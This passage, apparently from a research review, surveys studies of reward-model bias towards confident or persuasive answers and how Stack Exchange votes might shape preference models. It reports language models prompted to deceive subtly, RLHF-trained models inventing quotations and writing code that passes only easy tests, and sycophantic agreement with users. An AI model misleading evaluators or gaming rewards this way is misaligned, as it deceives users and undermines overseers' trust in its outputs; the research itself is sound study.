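The formula predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a weight of 0.24, far below the invented weight of 1.5 for confidence. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the strongest features, and truthfulness also helped. According to the researchers' online summary, assertiveness helped too.

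That is some of the most direct evidence so far that people reward confident wording, though it doesn't show whether assertiveness matters more to them than truthfulness. The measured weights are probably too small, because GPT-4 must have rated some features wrongly and the statistical method pulled all the weights towards zero.

### Convincing answers to mistaken users

Sharma and colleagues also tested false answers directly. They collected 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that a probability density can never exceed one. (It can: a number picked evenly from between 0 and 0.5 has a density of 2.) In each test a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers prepared different replies:

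- a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right"
- a correction with an explanation
- a persuasive paragraph supporting the misconception

To get the persuasive paragraphs, the researchers told a language model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 attempts for each misconception, and kept the one that a preference model scored highest.

The preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the false paragraph above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. This comes close to comparing a confident error with a hedged correct answer, since all the bare corrections used phrases like "I don't think" or "seems". But the corrections were also only one sentence long and gave no reasons, which alone could explain the result.

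The explained corrections were a fairer match for the false paragraphs, and the preference model usually scored the corrections higher. The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, according to how likely Claude 2 rated each to be true. At the hardest level, the preference model scored the false paragraph higher 45% of the time. Some statements at that level are debatable, such as the claim that junk food has made human diets worse. The researchers acknowledge that a few of the misconceptions may be true, so the 45% could be somewhat too high.

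Crowd-workers also compared the false paragraphs with the explained corrections. Five people judged each pair, for a total of 1,330 comparisons, and were asked not to look anything up. The workers tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so flattery could not explain a preference for the false paragraphs. Most Stack Exchange voters are in a similar position, because they judge answers to somebody else's question.

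### Choosing from thousands of answers

To test how best-of-N sampling affects such errors, Sharma and colleagues had the deceptive model write 4,096 answers to each misconception and used the Claude 2 preference model to pick one. On average, the chosen answer was more truthful when there were more to choose from. The preference model's scores must therefore have favored truthful answers to some extent. If the scores had been unrelated to truth, the chance of picking a truthful answer would have equaled the share of truthful answers that the deceptive model wrote, whatever the value of N.

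Results were much worse on the hardest misconceptions, where the chosen answer supported the misconception in about 75% of cases. In about 25% of cases, none of the 4,096 answers was truthful, so even an ideal selector would have failed. In about half, a truthful answer was available but a false one scored higher.

On more ordinary prompts, with N up to 32, best-of-N made a model less likely to adopt a wrong answer that the user had suggested or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But it made the model's feedback on a piece of writing depend more on whether the user had said they liked it. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, both this bias in feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes increased.

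Training against a preference model can therefore reduce one form of agreement with mistakes while increasing another. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so human preferences can't be the only cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of open models from successive stages of training. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every model with later training did. That later training includes imitating example conversations as well as learning from preferences, so the result doesn't show that preference labels are the cause.

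In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that research on sycophancy does not examine how people perceive the answers. The test with crowd-workers partly avoids this problem because people judged the answers. But they said only which answer was better, not whether either seemed insincere or flattering.

### RLHF and evaluators in a hurry

The persuasive paragraphs came from a model instructed to deceive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether RLHF could produce convincing errors without that instruction. They trained language models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks and had people judge the models' answers from before and after training.

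In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed the full set of tests, 34 on average.

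The researchers used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The rule also matched the evaluators' verdicts better than true correctness did (a correlation of 0.59 versus 0.49).

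Evaluators judged answers to 250 questions for each task. Correctness hardly improved in any of the three set-ups, but the answers became more convincing:

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
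| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the reading task, random guessing would be wrong half the time, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This makes the comparison fairer because it excludes questions on which the model's correctness changed.

In the reading task, the trained models gave more consistent arguments and invented better evidence, rather than simply adopting a firmer tone. One defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up quotations full of economic figures, and the evaluator cited those figures as a reason for agreeing. In the programming task, the wrong programs became harder to read and better at passing simple tests. One passed all four tests an evaluator wrote, but only 27% of the full set.

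Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540), so carelessness doesn't explain their extra mistakes. When the researchers instead trained models with true correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate and evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the effect.

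### A replication with the missing text restored

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that these results show what RLHF normally does. They meant to build on the experiment, but the model they trained for the reading task gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions.

They traced this to the training code, which cut each passage from an average of about 5,000 tokens to about 480. According to their check with GPT-4o, 86 to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the language model's argument, without the passage. The language model therefore couldn't learn to be right, and the reward models couldn't have recognised a right answer, so the language model could earn a higher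 reward only by arguing more convincingly.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, but gave both models the full passages. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

They then removed the passages again, keeping their other changes, to see how much the passages mattered. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains most of the failure to learn. They defined *reward hacking* as accuracy falling while the reward rises, and that did not happen in this run. But a reward that rises while accuracy stays near chance would still fit Wen and colleagues' main claim, that answers become more convincing without becoming more correct.

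The replication had no human evaluators, so it can't show whether people would still have approved more wrong answers after the repairs. It also left out the other reward model for reading and did not retrain the programming models. The programming code had a milder version of the same fault, which cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this fault explained most of the programming result.

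*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the version of the critique posted on LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that common training software also shortens texts and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They left the passage out of the reward model's input to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. That is reasonable to study, but the original paper did not mention either limitation and presented the set-up as standard practice. Its results for the reading task are better evidence of what happens when a reward model cannot check the facts than of what RLHF does by default.

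### From chatbot ratings to forum votes

None of these experiments used Stack Exchange votes, but they are still relevant to the claim's fourth link, that training against a preference model's scores strengthens its bias. That link is about how flawed scores affect training, whatever caused the flaws. When the scores don't penalize an error, a language model can gain reward by making the error more convincing.

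The programming reward also closely resembles acceptance on Stack Overflow. An asker who accepts an answer after trying it on two examples applies much the same test, and Lundblad's Java code would pass it. A language model rewarded based on such tests could learn to write code that works on the obvious inputs and fails on the others.

A preference model trained on votes also often has too little information, because its input usually lacks comments and dates. When it would need these to detect a mistake, the original reading experiment may be a fair guide to what RLHF would do. When the model can identify the right answer, as the largest WorldPM model often could, the repaired version is a better guide, and training should mostly improve accuracy.

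Chandna and colleagues also distinguish trained annotators from ordinary users. They doubt the evidence about annotators but accept that optimising for user feedback has led real chatbots to mislead people. Forum votes come from users, most of whom have no instructions or answer key.

### Small samples, time limits and old models

The human studies were small. Kabir and colleagues' percentages rest on twelve people, so a few different choices would change them noticeably. Wen and colleagues' figures for approved errors rest on about a hundred questions per set-up. The effect in their study was widespread, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after RLHF. With only ten evaluators, the programming result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). The larger crowd-worker study found that people usually preferred the truth, which is evidence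 against concluding from the smaller studies that readers are easy to fool.

Time limits probably increased the evaluators' error rates. Reading 5,000 tokens takes about fifteen minutes, and the evaluators had three, so they had to search for the relevant lines or trust the model's quotations. With more time, they might have caught the invented evidence. But voters on a Q&A site may also decide quickly. And the programming evaluators missed many errors even though they had ten minutes and could run the code.

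All the models in the human studies are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. The remaining mistakes may be harder to notice, because training removes the obvious ones most easily. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model's error rate falls from 50% to 5%, while the share of its errors that readers miss rises from 40% to 80%. Undetected errors would fall from 20% of all answers to 4%, a large improvement for users. But anyone collecting preference labels would be relying on readers who miss most of the remaining errors.

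## Reward models that favour stated certainty

Since 2024, several teams have tested whether reward models favour confidence by having them score two versions of the same answer that differ only in how sure they sound. Almost every model tested scored the surer version higher, even when the answer was wrong. But these models learned mostly from annotators and AI judges, so the results are only indirect evidence about forum votes.

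### One answer with two confidence scores

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after RLHF or DPO. They asked each model to answer questions and rate its confidence from 0 to 10. The models gave a wide range of ratings before this training and mostly high ones after it. The researchers suspected that reward models were the cause.

To check, they took the answer pairs in RewardBench and added confidence ratings of their own. High confidence was a random number from 7 to 10, and low confidence was a random number from 0 to 3. One answer explained how to give a car a thorough clean and ended with "Confidence: 2." There were four conditions:

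| Condition | The reward model compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No ratings | The better answer and the worse one | It usually scores the better answer higher |
| Reversed | The better answer with low confidence and the worse one with high confidence | It picks the worse answer much more often |
| Better answer twice | The better answer with high and with low confidence | It favours high confidence |
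| Worse answer twice | The worse answer with high and with low confidence | It favours high confidence |

All the reward models in the study favoured answers that stated high confidence, though some did so much more than others. Length can't explain the result, because "Confidence: 9" is as long as "Confidence: 2".

It is reasonable for a reward model to favour high confidence on the better answer. The last condition shows the fault most clearly, because a reward model that could recognise a bad answer should prefer the version that states low confidence. However, some of the worse answers in that condition are only less helpful, not wrong. The bias was also weaker without the instruction asking for a confidence rating, so part of it depends on that unusual format.

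### Expected calibration error

Researchers often measure overconfidence with *expected calibration error*. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

Suppose a model answers 20 questions. It gives ten answers with 90% confidence and gets six right, a gap of 0.3. It gives the other ten with 60% confidence and gets five right, a gap of 0.1. Each group contains half of the answers, so the error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2, where zero is perfect.

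A low error does not guarantee useful confidence ratings. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence has an error of zero, but its ratings don't help readers tell which answers to trust. Leng and colleagues therefore also report the *AUC*, the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means they separate them perfectly.

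### Two corrections

The first correction, PPO-M, is named after PPO, a common RLHF algorithm. It gives an existing reward model some extra training. Each preference pair becomes four texts, because both answers appear once with high confidence and once with low. The loss is

−log sigmoid(r(better, high) − r(better, low)) − log sigmoid(r(worse, low) − r(worse, high)).

The first part of the loss is small when high confidence raises the better answer's score, and the second is small when high confidence lowers the worse answer's score. If high confidence adds 1 point to both answers, the first part is 0.31 and the second is 1.31, so most of the adjustment removes the worse answer's bonus. The loss doesn't compare the two answers with each other, so the reward model must already distinguish better kinds of answer from worse ones.

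The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during RLHF. The training program removes the confidence rating from an answer and has the reward model score the rest. The adjusted reward is

r = r̂ + w(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5),

where r̂ is the score without the rating, Δ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The number w sets the strength of the adjustment, and the researchers used 2. If the running average is 1, two example answers earn these rewards:

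| Score without the rating | Reward at s = 0.2 | Reward at s = 0.5 | Reward at s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (above average) | 1.8 | 3 | 4.6 |
| −1 (below average) | 0.2 | −1 | −2.6 |

Neither correction teaches a model exactly what "7 out of 10" should mean. PPO-M puts 7 and 10 in the same high category. In PPO-C, the reward changes linearly with s, so the best rating is always at one end of the scale. A model that expects an above-average score gets the highest reward by stating full confidence, even if it is only moderately sure.

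### Results of the corrections

Leng and colleagues tried both on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the expected calibration error when the model answered without writing out its reasoning. For the third column of numbers, the researchers used the ordinary reward model but asked for a confidence rating in a quarter of the single-question training prompts.

| Test | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with ratings, uncorrected | PPO-M | PPO-C |
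|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Science | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Common sense | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Counting objects | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

Both corrections gave a lower error than ordinary RLHF on all six tests, and did the same for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Llama's accuracy stayed within 2.5 percentage points of its accuracy after ordinary RLHF.

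Calibration error fell on four of the six tests in these rows, probably helped by better accuracy, so they don't fit the paper's general statement that ordinary RLHF worsens calibration well. The damage is clearer in the uncorrected runs with ratings, where RLHF raised the error on five tests. The AUC in those runs was between 0.50 and 0.52, so the model's stated confidence had become almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. A reward model's bias towards high ratings seems to do most harm when the answers it scores contain ratings.

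With the corrections, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.61, about the same range as before RLHF. The corrections therefore seem to have lowered the model's stated confidence in general more than they improved its ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. On the questions about misconceptions, the model answered fewer than half correctly, yet its most probable confidence rating was typically 10 after ordinary RLHF and 9 after PPO-M. On school mathematics, it was right about one time in ten, but judging by the calibration error, its average stated confidence fell only from about 99% to 91% with PPO-C.

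When the researchers strengthened the correction by raising w from 0.5 to 2, the error on common-sense questions fell from 0.16 to 0.05, but the model's score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, also fell from 14.7 to 13.7. Using both corrections together worked no better than using one.

The loss from PPO-M can also be added to DPO. Doing so lowered a Mistral model's error on misconceptions from 0.29 to 0.10. Ordinary DPO on the same extra pairs lowered it to 0.21, so the confidence terms account for a little over half of the improvement.

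### A preferred answer can still be wrong

Leng and colleagues count it as an advantage that neither correction needs an answer key. But without one, PPO-M has to treat the preferred answer as the one that deserves confidence, and PPO-C has to treat any answer with an above-average reward as deserving it.

On Q&A data, PPO-M would sometimes teach a reward model to favour confidence in the wrong answer. Suppose a preference pair ranks the Java code that trusts every security certificate, which the asker accepted, above a safer fix with fewer votes. PPO-M would train the reward model to score the unsafe code higher with "Confidence: 9" than with "Confidence: 2", and the safer fix higher with "Confidence: 2" than with "Confidence: 9".

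Across many pairs, the effect depends on how often voters prefer a type of answer. If that type wins a fraction q of its pairs, the loss is smallest when high confidence adds log(q / (1 − q)) to its score. In the first section's invented example, a confident error beat a hedged correct answer 62% of the time. High confidence would then add about 0.5 to the error's score and subtract 0.5 from the correct answer's, and the model's confidence would match the answers' popularity.

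PPO-C has the same weakness if the reward model rates polished but wrong answers too highly, as readers often do. Rewards based on checked correctness avoid this. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), for example, uses rewards that penalise a wrong answer but not "I don't know".

To make their labels more reliable, the researchers discarded mathematics pairs in which both answers reached the same result, since the losing answer might be just as correct. Where scores existed, they kept pairs with large differences. The extra training for PPO-M used roughly 2,500 pairs from each of twelve datasets. One was the Stanford set of Reddit votes, from which they kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least 50. So about a twelfth of the pairs used to teach this reward model when to reward confidence came from forum votes.

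### Plain, emphatic and hedged wording

People usually write "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's", or simply give the answer. They rarely add a confidence rating from 0 to 10. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested how a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, scored such phrases. They asked for the capital of a country and had the model score only the opening words of a reply, with no city named.

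The reward model gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a plain opening would beat a hedged one more than 99% of the time, and an emphatic one would do so about 94% of the time. Emphatic openings scored more than 3 points below plain ones, so the model did not simply favour the greatest certainty.

The replies in these tests stop before the answer, so they don't differ in content. But it is unusual to score incomplete replies, and the gaps in score may be smaller for complete answers.

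Readers also treat plain statements as confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of an AI system's replies to difficult questions about capitals, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants chose to rely on the answer almost 90% of the time when the opening was plain or emphatic, and to look it up about 90% of the time when the opening was hedged.

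False confidence also had lasting effects in a game where another group could see the full answers. Five confidently worded wrong answers in the first 20 rounds lowered participants' average in the remaining 30 rounds to 86%, even though the system's wording was accurate by then. Participants who instead saw correct answers with needless hedges early on recovered and averaged 98%.

### What the annotators preferred

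Zhou and colleagues then searched the four datasets that OpenAssistant had used to train the reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, and emphatic phrases in 2.72% and 2.95%. Within pairs, hedged texts won about 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. The data therefore show a preference against hedging but no general preference for emphasis.

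The penalty for hedging is small, and it may arise because hedged answers are less often correct rather than because reward models are biased against hedging. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine language models to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, 32% of the hedged answers were correct, compared with 53% of the emphatic ones.

The reward model's penalty looks much larger than the annotators'. Part of the difference must come from the artificial test, but the model may also have exaggerated a weak pattern, as preference models can do with length.

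Later models also hedge too little, but they rarely use emphatic wording. Zhou and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3 used more hedges than emphatic phrases before RLHF, and the reverse afterwards. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of language models' wrong answers contained no hedge, but only 2.1% used assertive wording. Hedges were still somewhat useful as a warning, because 64% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40% of the others.

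### Confident errors against hedged correct answers

The comparison closest to the question about Q&A sites is between a plainly worded wrong answer and a hedged correct one. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with five reward models: the OpenAssistant model and four newer ones, including the one at the top of the RewardBench 2 rankings.

Each answer appeared in two forms. The plain form was "The answer is" followed by the answer, and the hedged form began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The questions came from four tests of reasoning and knowledge. Fein and colleagues argue that a good reward model should rank the four possible texts in this order:

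1. correct and plain
2. correct and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and plain

The reward models often did not follow this order. When the hedge was in the correct answer, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The table shows averages over the four tests, before and after a correction.

| Reward model | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong one | Hedged wrong answer beats the same answer stated plainly |
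|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 40% → 49% | 34% → 46% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 28% → 60% | 5% → 60% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen, 8 billion | 53% → 74% | 13% → 64% |
| Allen Institute for AI, Llama, 8 billion | 52% → 75% | 26% → 70% |
| Skywork V2, Llama, 8 billion | 46% → 72% | 5% → 60% |

The uncorrected figures in the first column range from 28% to 53%, so the first section's invented figure of 38% is plausible for a reward model. The top-ranked model, the Llama version of Skywork V2, scored the confident error higher more than half the time.

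Some of this is lack of knowledge. The OpenAssistant model was close to guessing even when both answers were plain, so its 40% is weak evidence of how it weighs confidence against correctness. The second column is better evidence of bias because the two texts contain the same wrong answer. The one exception to the general pattern was on PlausibleQA, a test with believable wrong choices, where the Allen Institute's model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 63% of the time.

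The hedge also makes answers longer, and Fein and colleagues found that several of the newer models penalise length. The OpenAssistant model, which rewards length, penalised the hedge least, by 9.4 points. Length may therefore explain some of the differences between models, but it can't explain Leng and colleagues' results, because both versions were equally long.

### Removing a direction

A reward model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an *internal representation*, before calculating a score. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists separately for hedged answers and for plain versions of the same answers. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the model's internal space associated with hedging.

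They then removed that direction from every new text before the last step of scoring. If **h** is the internal representation and **p** is the direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected representation is

**h** − α(**p** · **h**)**p**.

The product **p** · **h** measures how far the text lies along the direction **p**. Setting α = 1 removes that component entirely. For example, if **h** is (3, 4) and **p** is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The correction needs a few hundred example questions from each test but doesn't require retraining the reward model.

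The correction reduced the average penalty on hedged correct answers to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, depending on the model. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 averaged 70.1% both before and after, so the correction did little damage to the models' other judgements.

The corrected models still favoured plain answers over hedged ones on some questions. On questions where the top-ranked model could pick the right answer, it scored the plain version of that answer higher 59 to 74% of the time, depending on the test. On questions where it had picked a wrong answer, it did so only 23 to 51% of the time. Before the correction, it had favoured the plain version at least 87% of the time in both cases. The bias had apparently obscured some useful information about the model's uncertainty.

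A further experiment shows that too much correction can remove this information. The researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the rating a reward model favoured and its accuracy. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the top-ranked model, full correction lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength correction left it unchanged. A developer would have to choose the strength separately for each model.

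The hedging tests used the same phrase as the examples that defined the direction, so the models might respond differently to other hedges. Fein and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.1 rate the uncertainty of ordinary answers in 257 pairs whose ranking the correction had reversed. The answers ranked higher after the correction averaged 3.29 out of 10, compared with 2.40 for those ranked higher before it. The correction therefore seems to affect other wording too, but only modestly. They did not train a language model with the corrected scores, so the correction's effect on chatbots is unknown.

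### Fixing one bias can strengthen another

Zhou and colleagues warned that swapping labels to favour hedged answers might introduce new biases. A later experiment found that a correction for length had a side effect of this kind. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against the top-ranked reward model from the previous study. In some runs they subtracted a penalty that grew with the answer's length in tokens.

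| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice results would have thought the correction had worked. The researchers ran each setting four times with different random starts.

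Their explanation is that the features of answers are linked, so lowering the reward for one feature changes how much of the others a language model produces. They work this out for a simplified case in which the reward is a weighted sum of features and the features follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. If a correction removes a weight of 1 from length, the average of another feature changes by

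−ρ / β,

where ρ is the correlation between length and that feature in the starting model's answers, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose longer answers tend to sound less confident, with a correlation of −0.3. With β = 1, removing the reward for length raises average confidence by 0.3 standard deviations. If the correlation in another starting model is zero, the same correction leaves confidence alone.

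The reward model and its benchmark scores are identical in both cases. Lamparth and colleagues prove from such examples that no test of the reward model on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases and found that none reported enough to rule out that the problem had moved. They recommend trying a corrected reward model on at least two different language models and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the resulting answers.

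Part of the change in this experiment may have a simpler explanation. A phrase like "I'm not entirely sure, but" uses tokens, so a length penalty directly discourages hedging. Accuracy also fell much more than confidence rose, possibly because shorter answers left out useful facts or reasoning. A correction for overconfidence might lead a model to hedge answers it reliably gets right, but the researchers didn't test one.

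The runs without a length penalty left stated confidence and trivia accuracy roughly unchanged, even though Fein and colleagues had found a strong bias against hedging in the same reward model. A biased reward model therefore doesn't always make a language model more confident. Leng and colleagues' ordinary RLHF runs also support this, since the clearest damage appeared only when the training prompts asked for confidence ratings.

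### From annotators and AI judges to forum voters

The training data behind these reward models differ from Stack Exchange votes:

- The OpenAssistant model learned from comparisons of web-search answers, summaries and chatbot replies, and from a set of synthetic pairs.
- Leng and colleagues' Mistral reward model learned from 80,000 pairs in an earlier Skywork dataset.
- The Skywork V2 models learned from 26 million pairs that people and AI systems had selected together.

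Annotators and AI judges usually compare two chatbot answers, and they may see a hedge as a failure to do the job. Forum voters could punish hedging less than annotators do, because they may value an honest warning from a volunteer. They could also punish it more, because many want code to copy and can choose from several answers.

Factors other than votes also influence a reward model's bias. Fein and colleagues' three Skywork models had the same kind of training, but their losses ranged from 23 to 31 points when the correct answer was hedged. To isolate the effect of votes, researchers would need to compare a vote-trained model with one built on the same language model but trained on other preferences.

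Stack Exchange has enough hedged answers for a preference model to learn from. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) counted five hedging phrases, including "I think" and "it might be", in a large collection of text from the network. They occurred about 2.2 million times in answers, or roughly 64 times per thousand answers. If each occurrence were in a different answer and hedges fell on answers at random, about 12% of preference pairs would contain exactly one hedged answer. In a set of 15 million pairs like WorldPM's, that would be 1.8 million. The true number could be lower, because some answers contain several hedges and one of the phrases, "it should be", often expresses no doubt.

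None of these studies reports a test of hedging on a model trained mainly on Stack Exchange votes. The test would be fairly easy to run, since Qwen has published WorldPM and Hugging Face has published StackLLaMA's reward model. Researchers could use either model to score Fein and colleagues' four versions of each answer, then repeat the test with programming questions and more specific warnings, such as "this fails on an empty list". If the model penalised "I'm not entirely sure" but not the specific warning, it would have learned to penalise vagueness more than honesty about an answer's limits.

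## Correcting the labels and the reward

Developers who distrust forum votes can change the labels before they train the preference model, or change the reward that a language model receives afterwards. Adding deliberately wrong answers and filtering votes with an existing reward model both change which pairs the preference model learns from. Other corrections keep the pairs and add information that the vote count leaves out, such as dates, comments and test results.

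An invented example shows what each correction does. In January 2010 someone asked how to download a web page in Python and accepted a same-day answer that recommended `urllib2` without expressing any doubt. Python 3 has no library with that name, so the code now fails. In January 2018 another user posted code that uses the replacement, `urllib.request`, and added: "I think this is the right way now, but I've only tested it on 3.6."

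In a copy of the site from January 2020, the old answer has 500 net votes and the new one has 60. The old answer got 460 of those votes before the new one was posted and 40 after. Labels based on net votes mark the old answer as better.

### Dividing votes by time and readers

Since the old answer had eight more years to collect votes, a developer might compare rates instead of totals. Several ways of doing this give different results:

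| Measure | Old answer | New answer | Labelled better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net votes | 500 | 60 | Old |
| Votes per year since posting | 50 | 30 | Old |
| Votes that lose half their value each year | 42 | 32 | Old |
| Votes since January 2018 | 40 | 60 | New |
| Votes since January 2018 per thousand people who looked at the answer | 0.4 | 2.0 | New |

The third row uses the formula from Stack Overflow's Trending order and assumes that votes arrived at one steady rate before January 2018 and another after it. Halving the weight of votes each year shrinks the old answer's lead but doesn't remove it, because the 460 old votes still have some weight. Counting only the votes cast while both answers were on the page reverses the label.

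The last row also allows for position. If V is an answer's net votes over some period, n_t the number of people who visited the page in month t, k_t the answer's position that month, and e(k) the chance that a visitor looks at position k, the corrected rate is

V / Σ n_t e(k_t).

The figures in the table assume 100,000 visitors since January 2018, of whom 90% looked at the old answer at the top and 30% looked at the new one further down. Such rates are unreliable for very new answers, because three votes in an answer's first week works out to 156 a year.

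Finding e(k) is the hard part, because a site's vote records don't show which answers each visitor looked at. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) treats this exposure as unobserved. It estimates the votes a response would have received under other conditions, using the existing votes, the displayed rank and features that people notice before reading.

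An ordinary regression would often give a correction of the wrong size. Dev and colleagues found that it understated the effect of gold badges by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2, and that the biases differ between sites, so each site would need its own correction. Dividing by exposure doesn't remove the influence of earlier votes, which may be large. In an experiment by Glenski and colleagues, which Dev and colleagues describe, people judged 400 pairs of images in a game that hid the Reddit scores, and the scores predicted their judgements poorly. Dev and colleagues suggest that sites could hide scores and badges until a person has voted.

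The timing rule that Stanford's researchers used on Reddit votes requires no estimation, and it would discard the Python pair because the earlier answer has more votes. One line of their description reverses the rule, apparently by mistake. A developer who followed that line would keep the Python pair, label the old answer as better, and discard pairs in which a newer answer had overtaken an older one. Stanford NLP's larger successor dataset, *SHP-2*, includes Stack Exchange data as well as Reddit data.

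None of these corrections helps if people still prefer the wrong answer after seeing both.

### Comments and edits that report faults

Someone has probably complained about `urllib2` in a comment. The search for obsolete answers described earlier used such complaints, and a developer could also use them to correct labels. The questions are how much information the comments hold and whether voters see it.

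Stack Overflow normally shows at most five comments under an answer and hides the rest behind a link. It ranks comments by upvotes and breaks ties by age, oldest first. *Does the hiding mechanism for Stack Overflow comments work well?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examined 32.2 million comments on answers. About 88% had no upvotes, so age usually decided which ones readers saw.

Only 5.8% of answers had hidden comments, but these answers were popular. They had an average score of 11.1, compared with 3.0 for answers whose comments were all visible, and received about 30% of all views. The researchers read 384 hidden and 384 visible comments and sorted them into seven categories, including praise, weaknesses, improvements and additional information. They judged 73% of the hidden comments and 75% of the visible ones informative.

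Among answers with hidden comments, Zhang and colleagues found 6,523 comments containing "obsolete" or "outdate", and the site hid 42.5% of them. It hid 38.9% of comments containing "vulnerable" and 36.7% of those containing "error". The researchers conclude that the site is much more likely to hide warnings about obsolescence because these tend to arrive late. Their figures don't support this well, since the site hid 40.5% of all comments under these answers. Warnings seem to be about as visible as other comments, which still means that many voters never see them.

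Developers who use the public copy of the site's data also get the hidden comments, but these are hard to turn into labels. A keyword search misses complaints such as "urllib2 doesn't exist in Python 3" and produces false alarms, such as a comment that an answer "works awesome" apart from a single deprecated function. About half of all answers have no comments, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that an answer is right.

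The complaint about `urllib2` also doesn't show that the newer answer works, so it would justify discarding the Python pair or weakening its label, but reversing the label would require a further check. Adding comments to the preference model's input wouldn't help much, because the chatbot answers it later scores won't have comments.

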